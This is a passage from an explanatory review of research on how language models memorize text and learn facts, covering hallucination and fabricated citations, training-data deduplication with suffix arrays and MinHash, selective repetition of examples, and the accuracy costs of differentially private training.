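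Models needed at least 20 passes through the data to come close to the lowest hallucination rate possible for their size. Developers usually train on web text for only one or a few passes, but web text often repeats the same fact, whereas this database stated each fact once. Even the largest model, after the longest training on the smallest version of the database, was wrong about 5% of the time on facts it had seen. The rate fell to about 1.5% when the model always gave its most probable answer, but the model then gave fewer of the correct answers to questions that have several, such as who wrote a particular paper.

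The hallucination rate on entries a model had not seen never fell below 50% for any model, and it began to rise after many passes. For a given model and number of passes, training on more entries led to more errors on seen facts, as expected from the limits on storage. To keep errors on seen facts to 5%, a model had to be about ten times larger than the size usually considered the best use of computing power.

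These 20 passes are not comparable with the 16 copies at which Hubble's larger model began to recite, so the two numbers do not show that facts are harder to learn than wording. The model trained by Hron and colleagues had to learn millions of facts at the same time, while Hubble's repeated texts were a tiny part of its training data. Every fact in the database also had a single fixed wording, so a model that supplied the right object was completing a training string. Hron and colleagues measured hallucination, and their experiment cannot distinguish learning a fact from memorizing its wording.

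### When the fact is a string of words: citations

The title in a bibliographic reference also has only one correct wording, so a model cannot give an accurate reference without copying. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) reports a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1, without internet access, was asked to recommend five papers on each of 20 topics in computer science. Of the 100 references, 15 were completely correct, 68 were to real papers but had some details wrong, and 17 were to papers that do not exist.

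Niimi used each paper's citation count as a stand-in for how often its details appear in the training data, which OpenAI has not published. For the real papers, the generated references matched the true ones steadily better as the logarithm of the citation count rose (a correlation of 0.75). Niimi estimates that the model begins to shift from inventing references to recalling them at about 90 citations, and recalls them almost verbatim at about 1,250. An earlier version of the study, *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025), put the second threshold at about 1,000 and noted that the model recalled these references from a very short prompt. Models seem able to recall well-known strings without the long prompts that helped Carlini and colleagues extract text.

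Near-perfect references begin to appear at the upper threshold, but errors continue above it. Niimi gives examples of errors on papers with 3,143, 12,218 and 19,612 citations. In the last case, the model combined the author list from a famous paper on generative adversarial networks, a method for generating images, with a title that sounds like a survey of the field. Niimi's explanation is that the model blended several well-known papers with similar titles, and more repetition of each paper would not obviously prevent that.

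The model also needed different amounts of exposure to learn different parts of a reference. It learned titles and first authors earliest. It seldom got co-authors and journals right for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations, and its accuracy on the year was unrelated to the citation count. People mention a paper's title and first author in many places but usually give the other details only in reference lists, so the model has probably seen those details less often.

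Niimi regards hallucination and memorization as two outcomes of one process, and for references that seems right, since fewer inventions mean more exact copying. That copying is harmless, though, and the study does not show whether GPT-4.1 can recite the papers themselves. Frequency is also not the only factor. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) gave ten models the same prompts and found that they fabricated between 11.4% and 56.8% of their citations, depending on the model. GPT-5-mini had the lowest rate, but both GPT-5 models tested gave far fewer citations than the others, which may partly explain why they did better.

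### Both measured in one experiment

In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) tracked copying and factual knowledge during the same training. They used GPT-4o to invent 100 events and write a structured fact sheet about each. GPT-4o then used each sheet to write documents in five styles: news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts. It also wrote questions about the events, and the researchers discarded those it could answer without seeing the documents. They then continued training several open models on a mixture of 5% invented documents and 95% ordinary web text. The models never saw the questions in training.

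With enough repetition, the models learned to reproduce the last 50 tokens of the documents word for word. In an early phase, lasting less than five passes through the documents, they also got better at predicting unseen documents about the same events. Their accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose in this phase too, well before the strongest models could recite all the endings. After this phase, their predictions of the unseen documents got worse while they kept memorizing the training documents. When invented documents made up half or all of the mixture, this early improvement disappeared and the models seemed to go straight to memorizing.

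Models trained on the fact sheets instead of the documents memorized most of the sheets almost perfectly but improved least on the questions. The models learned more from five retellings in different styles, although a human reader would probably find a plain list of facts easiest to learn from. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) also found, using artificial biographies, that models need some variety in the text to acquire knowledge they can use flexibly.

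Some of the difference may come from repetition rather than terseness, because the set of fact sheets was much smaller than the set of documents and the models went through it many more times in the same number of steps. More seriously, accuracy rose almost as much on questions about events that Kirchenbauer and colleagues had left out of the training entirely, so much of the improvement may reflect familiarity with how GPT-4o writes such stories and questions. Multiple-choice tests also measure recognition rather than recall, and the two emerge at different points in training, according to *The Future of Facts* (2026). *FictionalQA* is good evidence that heavy copying can occur with little usable knowledge, but weaker evidence that models can learn facts without copying.

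### Is there a safe range of exposure?

If the model sees a fact only in identical copies of one text, the safe range looks narrow and may not exist. In Hubble, exact copying became measurable at about 16 copies. At that point the larger model could already complete the biographies from their own text but was much less reliable when given only a name. By the time a user can get Marwick's trade with a plain question, the biographer's sentence may well be extractable. This is an inference, because copying was measured on the passages and recall on the biographies. None of these experiments plotted copying and free recall for the same documents at every number of copies.

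A model is more likely to learn a fact without memorizing the text when many people describe the fact in their own words. Suppose 64 documents mention the church clocks. If they are all copies of one biography, the model is trained on both the fact and the sentence 64 times. If 64 people wrote them independently, it is trained on the fact 64 times but on each sentence only once, and after one exposure even a 6.9-billion-weight model could continue a passage for only about 12 tokens. The variety should also make the fact easier to recall. So for widely discussed facts, there is probably a wide range of repetition in which a model learns the fact and memorizes none of the sentences. Wei and colleagues came close to testing this with their paraphrased biographies, but they report only how well the models learned the details, not whether the models could recite the individual paraphrases.

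The tension is hard to resolve for rare facts. A model usually sees a fact that appears in one document, the kind the monofact bound is based on, too few times to learn either the fact or its wording. If other websites republish that document hundreds of times, the model sees the fact more often, but always in the same words. Larger models do not clearly help, because they know more rare facts but also copy text after fewer exposures, and nobody has measured which effect grows faster with model size.

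A model can also get better at recalling a fact without seeing it more often. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), models that had learned facts only as plain statements often failed to produce them when prompted in another form, such as a list. A small amount of earlier practice with those forms, on other facts, raised accuracy substantially without further exposure to the wording of the target facts. The practice worked even when its answers were wrong, so the models must have learned how to respond to a form of request rather than the facts in it. The experiment did not measure copying.

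## What deduplication does to copying and to accuracy

The more often a text occurs in the training data, the more readily a model copies it, so deduplication, which removes the repeats, is an obvious way to reduce copying. Web data contain many repeats. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found one 61-word advertising sentence 61,036 times in C4, a widely used collection of web pages. But repetition also helps models learn facts, and Miao and Kearns argue that some deliberate repetition makes them hallucinate less.

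### Two ways to find repeated text

Comparing every document with every other would take far too long for C4's 360 million pages, so Lee and colleagues used two faster procedures.

Exact substring matching finds passages that recur word for word, even inside otherwise different documents. The program joins all the documents into one long string and sorts every position in it alphabetically by the text that starts there, which produces a suffix array. For the word "banana", the sorted endings are *a, ana, anana, banana, na, nana*. Repeats end up next to each other, as *ana* and *anana* do because "ana" occurs twice. One pass down the list therefore finds every repeat. Where two neighbours begin with the same 50 or more tokens, the program deletes the shared passage from one of the documents and keeps the rest of that document.

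MinHash finds whole documents that are nearly the same. It breaks each document into overlapping runs of five words and uses a hash function to turn every run into an arbitrary number. For a given hash function, the chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals *s*, the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs in both together. Lee and colleagues used 9,000 such numbers per document, in 450 groups of 20, and treated two documents as a possible match if all 20 numbers agreed in at least one group:

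$$P(\text{match}) = 1 - (1 - s^{20})^{450}$$

This gives a sharp cutoff. Pairs of documents that share 80% of their runs are flagged as possible matches 99.5% of the time, pairs that share 70% are flagged 30% of the time, and pairs that share half are almost never flagged. The program then checks each possible match by counting the edits needed to turn one document into the other, and keeps one document from each cluster of near-duplicates.

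C4's creators had already removed repeated paragraphs, but exact matching still flagged 7.2% of its tokens as duplicates, and MinHash flagged 3.0% of its documents. In RealNews, a collection of news articles, exact matching flagged 19.4% of tokens and MinHash flagged 13.6% of documents.

### How much less the models copy

Lee and colleagues trained three models with 1.5 billion weights each, one on the original C4 and one on each of its two deduplicated versions. They had each model generate 100,000 texts without a prompt and counted the tokens that were part of a sequence of at least 50 tokens copied from the training data.

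| Training data | Copied tokens after one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| Repeated passages removed | 0.14% | 0.17% |

Deduplication cut unprompted copying by a factor of 6 to 14. When Lee and colleagues prompted the models with the first 32 tokens of documents that had duplicates in C4, the model trained on the original data produced a near-copy of the continuation more than 40% of the time. The two models trained on deduplicated data did so less often, but they still copied these documents more than unique ones.

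Carlini and colleagues later ran an extraction test on the same three models and sorted the passages by how often they occurred in the original C4. Among passages that occurred fewer than 35 times, removing exact repeats cut the share the model reproduced from 3.6% to 1.2%. Deduplication helped for passages that occurred up to about 100 times but not for more frequent ones, and the models reproduced passages that occurred at least 408 times most often.

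### Why the most repeated texts survive

Carlini and colleagues suspect that deduplication misses some copies, which matters most for the most common texts. If a program misses 2% of copies, a text with 50 copies is left with one, but a text with 5,000 is left with 100.

Exact matching misses near-copies that differ by a word or two every few lines. C4 contains many automatically generated flight advertisements that differ only in the cities, months and number of flights, so two of them may never share 50 tokens in a row. MinHash can catch these, but it misses a passage, such as a licence, that appears in two pages with little else in common. Models still learn the wording from imperfect copies. According to *Merlin* (2026), Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye found that a near-duplicate adds about 0.8 times as much to memorization as an exact duplicate.

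Some developers also save computing time by splitting a large dataset into parts and deduplicating each part separately, which misses duplicates that fall in different parts. *DataComp-LM* (2024) reports that after one dataset was deduplicated in 16 parts, a single MinHash pass over the whole dataset would still have removed 45% of the documents.

More thorough deduplication may reduce copying more. Carlini and colleagues found that even a 66-billion-parameter model from the OPT family, whose developers had deduplicated their data, reproduced less of the Pile than a GPT-Neo model with 125 million parameters. But the OPT developers had also changed which sources they included, so the difference may not be due to deduplication.

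### Repeated text and repeated facts

Whether deduplication causes a model to learn fewer facts depends on how those facts came to be repeated. Suppose 50 websites publish the same agency article, which reports that the cave explorer Ilse Marwick once repaired church clocks. Another 50 articles, each by a different reporter, mention that her climbing partner trained as a baker.

| | Marwick's clocks | Her partner's baking |
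|---|---|---|
| Articles before deduplication | 50 copies of one article | 50 different articles |
| Articles after deduplication | 1 | 50 |
| Times the model sees the fact | 1 | 50 |
| Times the model sees each article | 1 | 1 |

Deduplication would still remove copies that had been slightly changed. Lee and colleagues found pairs of news stories that were identical except that one opened with "MINEOLA, N.Y." and the other with "(AP)", and MinHash detects such pairs. Deduplication would keep the 50 reporters' articles because, as Lee and colleagues note, people rarely express the same idea in identical words unless one is copying the other or both are quoting. For example, "She trained as a baker" and "her first job was in a bakery" have no run of five words in common.

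After deduplication, the fact about Marwick's clocks appears only once, so it is now a monofact. The monofact rate among these articles has risen from zero to 1 in 51. Deduplication therefore raises the monofact rate, but only through facts that had been repeated by copying.

It is less clear how much knowledge the model loses when the 49 copies are removed. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, into the training of the open model OLMo 7B. They showed it each passage ten times, either in identical copies or in ten paraphrases, and tracked the probability it gave to the key phrase of each fact. At first, identical copies raised this probability more than paraphrases did, even in sentences with new wording, so they taught facts as well as wording.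 The model then forgot the facts from identical copies faster, and by the end of the experiment the probabilities were about the same for both groups.

Chang and colleagues think the faster forgetting helps explain why deduplicated data produce better models. The evidence is thin. In the latest of the three training stages they tested, the model forgot reworded facts equally fast in both groups. Deduplication also reduces ten copies to one rather than replacing them with ten paraphrases.

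As models improve, repeated facts may also start to affect them more like repeated text. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared how training on a document and on its translation would shift a model's weights. The two shifts had little in common in weaker models, but their directions became more similar as models became more capable. For a strong model, 50 articles on the same fact may therefore be partly redundant. This need not lead to copying, since the articles share a meaning but not their wording, but the paper did not test for copying or factual recall.

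### The case for repeating some examples

Miao and Kearns start from the theorem that the hallucination rate is at least the monofact rate minus miscalibration. Repeating some training examples, which they call selective upweighting, makes the model overconfident about those examples. This raises miscalibration and so lowers the bound. They say their results challenge the assumption that deduplication is always beneficial.

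Their experiments needed control over how often facts occur. They gave each true fact a random number of copies from a Pareto distribution, in which most numbers are small and a few are very large. With a minimum of one copy, the chance of a fact having more than *x* copies is

$$P(\text{copies} > x) = x^{-\gamma}$$

A tenth of the facts have more than ten copies when γ is 1, compared with one in a thousand when γ is 3. The study then drew training examples at random from this pool, so a lower γ meant fewer monofacts. Bell-shaped distributions worked badly because, in an early version of the study, they produced monofact rates only within a range of roughly 70% to 90%.

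In the bigram models, Miao and Kearns counted a chosen set of film records one extra time. The early version of their paper reports that this cut hallucination by up to half, with the largest effect where monofacts were most common. Once they repeated every record, hallucination returned to its original level, because doubling everything leaves the proportions unchanged.

For example, a bigram model might be trained on only two records, "Reyes, comedy, 1994" and "Okafor, comedy, 2003". It predicts the year from "comedy" alone, so it often gives one name the other's year.

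| Output | Each record once | Reyes record ten times |
|---|---|---|
| Reyes, comedy, 1994 (true) | 25% | 82.6% |
| Okafor, comedy, 2003 (true) | 25% | 0.8% |
| Either false mixture | 50% | 16.5% |

Hallucination falls by two thirds, mostly because 91% of the output is now about Reyes. When a user asks for the year of Okafor's comedy, the model gives the wrong year 91% of the time, up from 50%. A model can therefore hallucinate less when it generates text freely and still answer questions less accurately about anything its developers did not repeat in the training data.

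Miao and Kearns recognize part of this risk, warning that a model might keep bringing up the repeated facts, as "Golden Gate Claude" did with the Golden Gate Bridge after Anthropic researchers amplified a single feature inside the model. They also measured how accurately their language models completed prompts, which the bigram experiments did not cover.

### Results in T5 and GPT-2

Miao and Kearns fine-tuned T5 and GPT-2, two older families of small language models, on biographical text. Their best result came from T5-Small at a monofact rate of 27.65%. Repeating 5% of the training examples ten times cut its hallucination rate by about 40%, while its accuracy on prompts stayed about the same. Upweighting lowered hallucination significantly in six of the eight configurations they tested.

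Because each of the chosen 5% appears ten times, they make up about a third of the examples in a pass (50 out of every 145).

Timing also mattered, but differently for the two model families. In GPT-2, upweighting late in training raised hallucination, while upweighting early lowered it by 8 to 10%. Miao and Kearns recommend repetition in the final stage of fine-tuning, which suits their T5 results but is the wrong advice for GPT-2. Current chatbots are built more like GPT-2, which generates text strictly from left to right, so GPT-2's smaller and less reliable effect is probably the better guide to them.

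Miao and Kearns did not measure verbatim copying, which probably rose because repetition is one of its main causes. T5 may also copy unusually little. Carlini and colleagues found that a T5 model with three billion weights reproduced 3.5% of passages that occurred 100 times in its training data, against 53.6% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. The tests differed, because T5 had to fill in missing words and GPT-Neo had to continue a passage, but the gap is large. Repeating examples may therefore carry a higher risk of copying in the models people actually use than in T5.

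Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, repeated the bigram experiment on a smaller scale, as a comparison for their work on privacy noise. Each fact combined a person, a food and a place, and 2,000 of the 25,000 combinations were true. They trained the model on 200 examples, some of them duplicated ten times, and had it generate 3,000 statements. Hallucination fell only modestly, and it did not fall steadily as they duplicated more facts. The unevenness is expected because the benefit has to disappear once every fact has been duplicated, but the small size of the effect is stronger evidence against a general rule.

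Even if upweighting works, it is a weak argument against deduplication. Miao and Kearns repeated true statements from a controlled dataset, whereas web data repeats whatever people and programs happen to copy, including 61,036 copies of an advertisement. A developer could deduplicate the web data first and repeat chosen examples afterwards. The early version of the study proposes reintroducing duplicates in a controlled way after pretraining. Miao and Kearns also leave open whether repetition would harm tasks that depend on rules, such as arithmetic.

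The survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) recommends deduplication as one way to reduce hallucination, specifically errors on over-represented examples, but does not report measuring the effect.

### Deduplication and benchmark scores

Lee and colleagues found that deduplication did not make models worse at predicting unseen text, and in some cases improved perplexity, a standard measure of prediction, by up to 10%. They named two possible harms but did not study them. Deduplication reduces memorization, which models need to answer questions from memory. Exact matching may also delete credits and source lines, because these often recur across documents, and leave the content, so the model learns a claim without learning who made it.

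Repeated text can also waste a lot of the computing power used in training. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) devoted 10% of the training tokens to repeated documents and varied how many times each one appeared. For a model with 344 million weights, roughly 100 to 150 repeats did the most damage. The model then predicted unseen text only as well as one trained without repeats on two thirds of the computing power. Far fewer or far more repeats generally did less damage. Ramesh and colleagues found that models with better perplexity could still have lower FactScores, so better prediction does not guarantee better accuracy.

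The most detailed benchmark tests come from FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token dataset built from 96 snapshots of the web. For *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) trained otherwise identical models on equal amounts of data from different versions of the dataset. Deduplicating all the snapshots together barely improved benchmark scores over no deduplication. Deduplicating each snapshot separately, which can leave up to 96 copies of a page in the data, led to higher scores.

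The lower scores after deduplication may reflect worse text rather than the loss of repetition itself. Deduplication across all the snapshots removed about 90% of the one from 2013, and a model trained on the remaining 10% did worse than one trained on the removed text. The remainder contained more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted pages. Good pages tend to stay online and reappear in later snapshots, so removing repeats from the older snapshots left mostly pages that had not stayed online.

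Deduplication improved results in other tests. In *Primus* (2025), a model trained on 230 million tokens of deduplicated cybersecurity text clearly outperformed one trained on the same amount of text with the duplicates left in. This is to be expected when the number of tokens is fixed, because removing duplicates makes room for more distinct documents.

None of these benchmarks measured hallucination. The FineWeb benchmarks include science and general-knowledge questions, but these are multiple-choice, so a model picks from the given answers and cannot invent one. *Primus* also used multiple-choice questions. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) compared deduplication methods on tests of word prediction and common sense. The FineWeb comparisons also did not measure copying.

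Pythia only partly fills the gap. Its developers released each model in two versions, one trained on the original data and one on deduplicated data. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) points out that both versions trained on about 300 billion tokens, but the deduplicated dataset has only 207 billion. The deduplicated models therefore went through their data about 1.45 times, which brought back some of the repetition that deduplication was meant to remove.

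Penedo and colleagues suggest that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing texts with hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing texts with fewer than about 100 copies may do harm. *FineWeb2* (2025), a follow-up covering many languages, removed duplicates and then repeated some documents according to how many copies they had originally had. This improved benchmark scores even in languages where deduplication alone had helped little.

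If Penedo and colleagues are right, reducing copying may conflict with preserving accuracy for moderately repeated texts, since Carlini and colleagues found that deduplication reduces copying only up to about 100 occurrences. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Penedo and colleagues counted documents and Carlini and colleagues counted short passages. The harm from deduplication is also to benchmark scores, not to any measure of hallucination. If the repeated documents help mainly because they are better written, a developer could avoid part of the conflict by keeping one copy of each and filtering out the bad pages.

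## What differentially private training does to accuracy

Deduplication reduces copying but doesn't guarantee any limit on it, because a program can always miss some duplicates. Differential privacy (DP) guarantees a mathematical limit on how much any single training record can change the trained model, but it makes the model less accurate on facts that appear in few records. Ramesh and colleagues found that models trained this way often invent something in place of such facts instead of just omitting them.

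### The guarantee

Take two training sets, *D* and *D′*, that are identical except that one contains an extra record, such as the biography of Ilse Marwick. A training procedure *A* is differentially private if, for every set *Y* of possible outcomes,

$$\Pr[A(D) \in Y] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in Y] + \delta$$

and the same holds with *D* and *D′* swapped. The formula compares probabilities because private training is partly random. An outcome can be anything that someone does with the finished model, including prompting it a million times in search of the biographer's sentence. The privacy budget ε limits how much more probable the extra record can make that outcome, and δ is a tiny allowance for the guarantee to fail. Since ε is an exponent, small changes matter a great deal: budgets of 2, 8 and 16 allow factors of about 7, 3,000 and 9 million.

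Such factors restrict long copies much more than short facts. Suppose a model trained without the biography has to guess Marwick's trade from 500 equally plausible ones, so it is right 0.2% of the time. At ε = 2, adding the biography can raise this to at most about 1.5%, so the model cannot reliably learn the trade from that record alone. At ε = 8, the formula no longer limits how often the model is right. But a 50-token passage in which each token has a probability of one in eight starts at about one in 10<sup>45</sup>. Apart from δ, the model would still almost never reproduce the passage if that probability were multiplied by 9 million.

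In principle, a loose privacy budget lets a model learn a fact from one record without being able to reproduce the record verbatim. The usual training method falls far short of this because it adds the same noise to everything the model learns.

The limit also weakens when a text is repeated. If it appears in *k* records, its effective budget is *k* times ε, so ten copies at ε = 2 allow a factor of about 485 million. DP therefore gives the least protection to the most repeated texts, which deduplication also handles worst.

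### How private training works

In ordinary training, the program computes a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction in which to shift each weight to lower the penalty. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, describe the standard private version, DP-SGD. Each step works like this:

1. The program picks a random batch of records and computes a separate gradient for each one.
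2. It clips the gradients, which means that it shortens any gradient above a fixed length, such as 1, without changing its direction.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to every number in the total.
4. It divides the result by the batch size and updates the weights.

Clipping caps what one record can contribute, and the noise hides whether the record contributed at all.

Suppose a training run has 100 steps, and consider only the direction in the weights that links Marwick with clocks. At each step the noise shifts the total in that direction by about 1, up or down. These shifts partly cancel, so over the whole run they add up to about 10, the square root of 100. The only biography of Marwick has a gradient of length 8, which clipping cuts to 1. If training uses the biography once, it adds 1 to the total, which is too small to distinguish from the noise. If 50 documents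 mention the clocks and each adds 1 in the same direction, they add 50, well above the noise. Dividing by the batch size shrinks the documents' contributions and the noise by the same factor, so it does not change the comparison.

The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of scale for VaultGemma, an open model with one billion weights that Google trained with DP from the start. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports 100,000 training steps with about 518,000 sequences in each, so training used each sequence in the 13-trillion-token dataset about four times. Noise of 0.61 per step adds up to about 194 over the run, while a single sequence can add at most about 4. Roughly 50 sequences would therefore have to push in the same direction to match the noise. The real number is probably higher, because documents that share a fact share only part of their gradients. The estimate also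 ignores how the optimizer adjusts each step.

Private training also favours smaller models. The noise added at each step does not grow with the batch, so larger batches dilute it, but they use computing power that could have gone into a larger model. In experiments with models of up to 778 million weights, McKenna and colleagues found that the best model size with private training is typically at least ten times smaller than without it. More computing power sometimes hardly helped unless the privacy budget or the dataset also grew. Smaller models can store fewer facts, so private training loses some accuracy even apart from the effect of the noise.

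### What counts as one record

For VaultGemma, a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which may contain several short documents or part of a long one. Google's training mixture included some documents up to seven times, and repeated sequences count as separate records under the guarantee of ε ≤ 2, so the effective privacy budget for a document that appears seven times is about 14. The guarantee also gives little protection to someone whose phone number appears on 300 web pages.

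Sinha and McKenna (2025), in a blog post also titled *VaultGemma*, write that protecting all of a user's data together would be better when developers know which data belong to which user. They add that VaultGemma essentially does not learn a fact if only one training sequence contains information about it, but can generally supply a fact that many sequences mention.

### Fine-tuning GPT-J with and without privacy

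Ramesh and colleagues tested how differentially private training affects hallucination. They fine-tuned GPT-J 6B, an open model whose original training data ends in 2020, on 20,355 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 articles on AI, mostly about products and models that did not exist in 2020, and 231 newer articles on science, whose subjects might already have been covered in GPT-J's original training data. The AI articles overlapped, so a private model had some chance of learning from them. For instance, the company DeepSeek appeared in its own article, in one on its chatbot, and in a page listing the name's meanings.

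The researchers then gave each model the title of a Wikipedia article and had it write the article. They used a second language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to check the result against the real article and produce a FactScore.

| Version of GPT-J | AI articles | Science articles | Articles from GPT-J's original training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 | 30.4 |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 | 29.5 |
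| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 | 30.6 |
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 | 29.7 |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score on the AI articles by 4.8 points. Private fine-tuning raised it by less than one point at ε = 16. At ε = 8 the model scored slightly lower than before fine-tuning, though Ramesh and colleagues accept that this drop could be due to chance. On the science articles, both private models kept about a third of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning. The differences between private and ordinary fine-tuning were statistically significant, except in one of the two tests for ε = 16 on the AI articles.

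The gaps are small and depend somewhat on the judge. When a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 checked the science articles instead, the gap between ordinary fine-tuning and private fine-tuning at ε = 8 shrank from 2.6 points to 1.7. It disappeared when the models also sampled words more randomly.

The runs differed in batch size as well as noise. The ordinary run used batches of 8 and the private runs used batches of 4,096, so the ordinary model received nearly 400 times as many updates. Private training calls for large batches, but without an ordinary run at the same batch size, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the noise.

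Human ratings support the overall result. Five computer science students rated claims that the ordinary model and the model trained at ε = 16 generated about AI topics. Ramesh and colleagues chose 15 topics on which both models had a FactScore of at least 50% and 15 on which both scored below 50%.

| | Without privacy | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-scoring articles: claims true | 0.51 | 0.43 |
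| Higher-scoring articles: claims supported by the source | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Lower-scoring articles: claims true | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Lower-scoring articles: claims supported by the source | 0.19 | 0.09 |

Private training reduced the share of supported claims much more than the share of true ones. Some of the unsupported claims were presumably true things that GPT-J had learned elsewhere, so a measure based on support, such as FactScore, can make private training look worse than it is. However, the automatic judge agreed with the humans less often about the private model than about the ordinary one, and the students found a large drop in support even in articles that the judge had rated well.

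### Missing knowledge or new errors?

Private fine-tuning might cause false statements by keeping the model from learning the new facts, so that it guesses, or by damaging knowledge it already has. The last column of the FactScore table is good evidence against damage, because the private models did about as well as the others on articles from GPT-J's original training data.

Ramesh and colleagues think that the noise also pushes a model toward particular falsehoods. Given the title "AlphaEvolve", the name of a Google DeepMind system that designs algorithms, the ordinary model wrongly described a scientific tool that generates molecular structures. The private models repeatedly described a video game with two types of enemies. Across the AI topics, the researchers counted claims that recurred in at least two of a model's articles on the same topic. For every recurring unsupported claim, the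 ordinary model made 0.49 recurring supported ones, compared with 0.38 at ε = 16 and 0.34 at ε = 8.

But failure to learn the new articles would by itself explain these figures. The researchers also fine-tuned a version of GPT-J without privacy on older Wikipedia articles only, so it learned the format but was never trained on the new articles. Its ratio was 0.35, almost the same as at ε = 8, and its FactScore on the AI articles was 30.3, lower than either private model's. A model that was never trained on text about AlphaEvolve will also guess what the name refers to, and may well make the same guess each time.

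Another result in the paper's appendix supports this. When Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned all the models only on older articles and then tested them on the new AI topics, the private models did better, scoring 36.7 at ε = 16 and 37.4 at ε = 8, against 32.7 for ordinary fine-tuning. The science scores also favoured the private models, although the printed averages cannot be correct given the quartiles beside them. When the training articles contained nothing about a topic, the noise did not make the models invent more about it.

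Ramesh and colleagues argue that the private models learned something from the new articles rather than just falling back on GPT-J's earlier knowledge. As evidence, they point out that the private models' predictions differed from the original model's more on new topics than on old ones. The FactScores suggest, though, that the private models learned few of the facts in those articles.

This lack of knowledge leads to hallucination because the models keep writing instead of stating that they lack the information. GPT-J's answers on AI topics were only slightly shorter at ε = 8, averaging 80 words and 10.2 claims, compared with 87 words and 11.1 claims without differential privacy (DP). Çano and Habernal (2025), in *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality*, tuned five models on three text collections and found that DP made the output shorter, less grammatical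 and less varied.

Ramesh and colleagues measured only accuracy, not whether their models copied the new articles, so for the private models the limit on copying comes from the privacy guarantee alone. That guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, had memorized at least 1% of the Pile. If private fine-tuning leaves the model's older knowledge intact, it probably leaves those memorized passages intact too.

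### Flatter predictions

Ramesh and colleagues trace the errors to flatter predictions, in which a private model spreads its probability over more possible next tokens. They measured this with the nucleus size, the smallest number of tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. Suppose that after "Ilse Marwick repaired church", an ordinary model gives "clocks" a probability of 0.92, for a nucleus size of 1. A private model might give "clocks" 0.50, "organs" 0.20, "bells" 0.15 and "roofs" 0.10, for a nucleus size of 4. If it samples from these probabilities, it names the wrong object half the time.

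GPT-J's nucleus grew as the privacy budget got stricter, but it also grew on old topics, where accuracy did not fall, so flattening cannot be the whole explanation. The main FactScore tests also used a sampling temperature of 0.3, which favours the most probable tokens. At that temperature, the private model in the example would produce "clocks" about 93% of the time, because "clocks" is still its most probable token.

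Accuracy suffers seriously only if the ranking of the tokens changes, so that "organs" becomes more likely than "clocks". Ramesh and colleagues found some sign of this. At ε = 16, the overlap between the private and ordinary models' nuclei was 0.71 on old topics and 0.62 on new ones, where 1 would mean identical sets. One would expect the lower overlap on new topics if the ordinary model had learned the new facts and the private one had not.

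They also added noise directly to a bigram model in their experiment on upweighting training examples. The model stores counts of how often each food follows each person and how often each place follows each food. They added random noise to every count, including the zeros, then reset negative results to zero. Hallucination increased steadily as they added more noise.

Suppose the training data link a person to two of 25 foods, once each, and training adds noise with a typical size of 1 to each food's count. About half of the other 23 foods then have positive counts. On average, these counts total 11.5, while the two real foods total about 2.4, so over 80% of the probability moves to foods that the data never linked to that person. Most of the resulting statements are false, since few of the possible combinations are true. The model becomes badly miscalibrated, but because it gives too much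 probability to unseen statements, it doesn't get the lower hallucination rate that the Kalai–Vempala bound allows a miscalibrated model.

However, the bigram model exaggerates the effect, because resetting negative counts to zero removes half of the noise but keeps the half that creates false links. DP-SGD instead adds noise to gradients, where positive and negative errors can cancel over many steps.

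### How often a fact has to appear

Ramesh and colleagues tested how much repetition a private model needs to learn a fact. They trained GPT-2, a small model, on 30 invented facts, such as the capital of the fictional country Zephyria. Each fact appeared between 1 and 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. They counted a fact as learned if the model, given the start of the training sentence, assigned the right answer a probability of at least one half.

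| Privacy budget | Repetitions per pass, pretrained GPT-2 | Repetitions per pass, GPT-2 trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 1311 | 7 or 30 (the paper gives both) | 30 |
| 30 | 60 | Not learned |
| 13 or less | Not learned | Not learned |

Without noise, the pretrained model learned facts that appeared once per pass. The lower figure at ε = 1311 is probably correct, because the paper contrasts it with 30 for the model trained from scratch. A privacy budget of 1311 offers no meaningful protection, but the noise still raised the number of repetitions needed to learn a fact. At ε = 13, 900 repetitions (60 in each of 15 passes) were not enough.

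These thresholds do not apply to large models, because the dataset contained only 580 sentences per pass. The same noise gives far more privacy with a large dataset, because training uses each record in only a tiny fraction of its steps. Noise multipliers of 0.5 and 0.7 gave privacy budgets of 30 and 13 in this experiment, whereas 0.61 gave VaultGemma a budget of 2. VaultGemma answers some trivia questions correctly, so a model can learn facts under a budget much stricter than 13.

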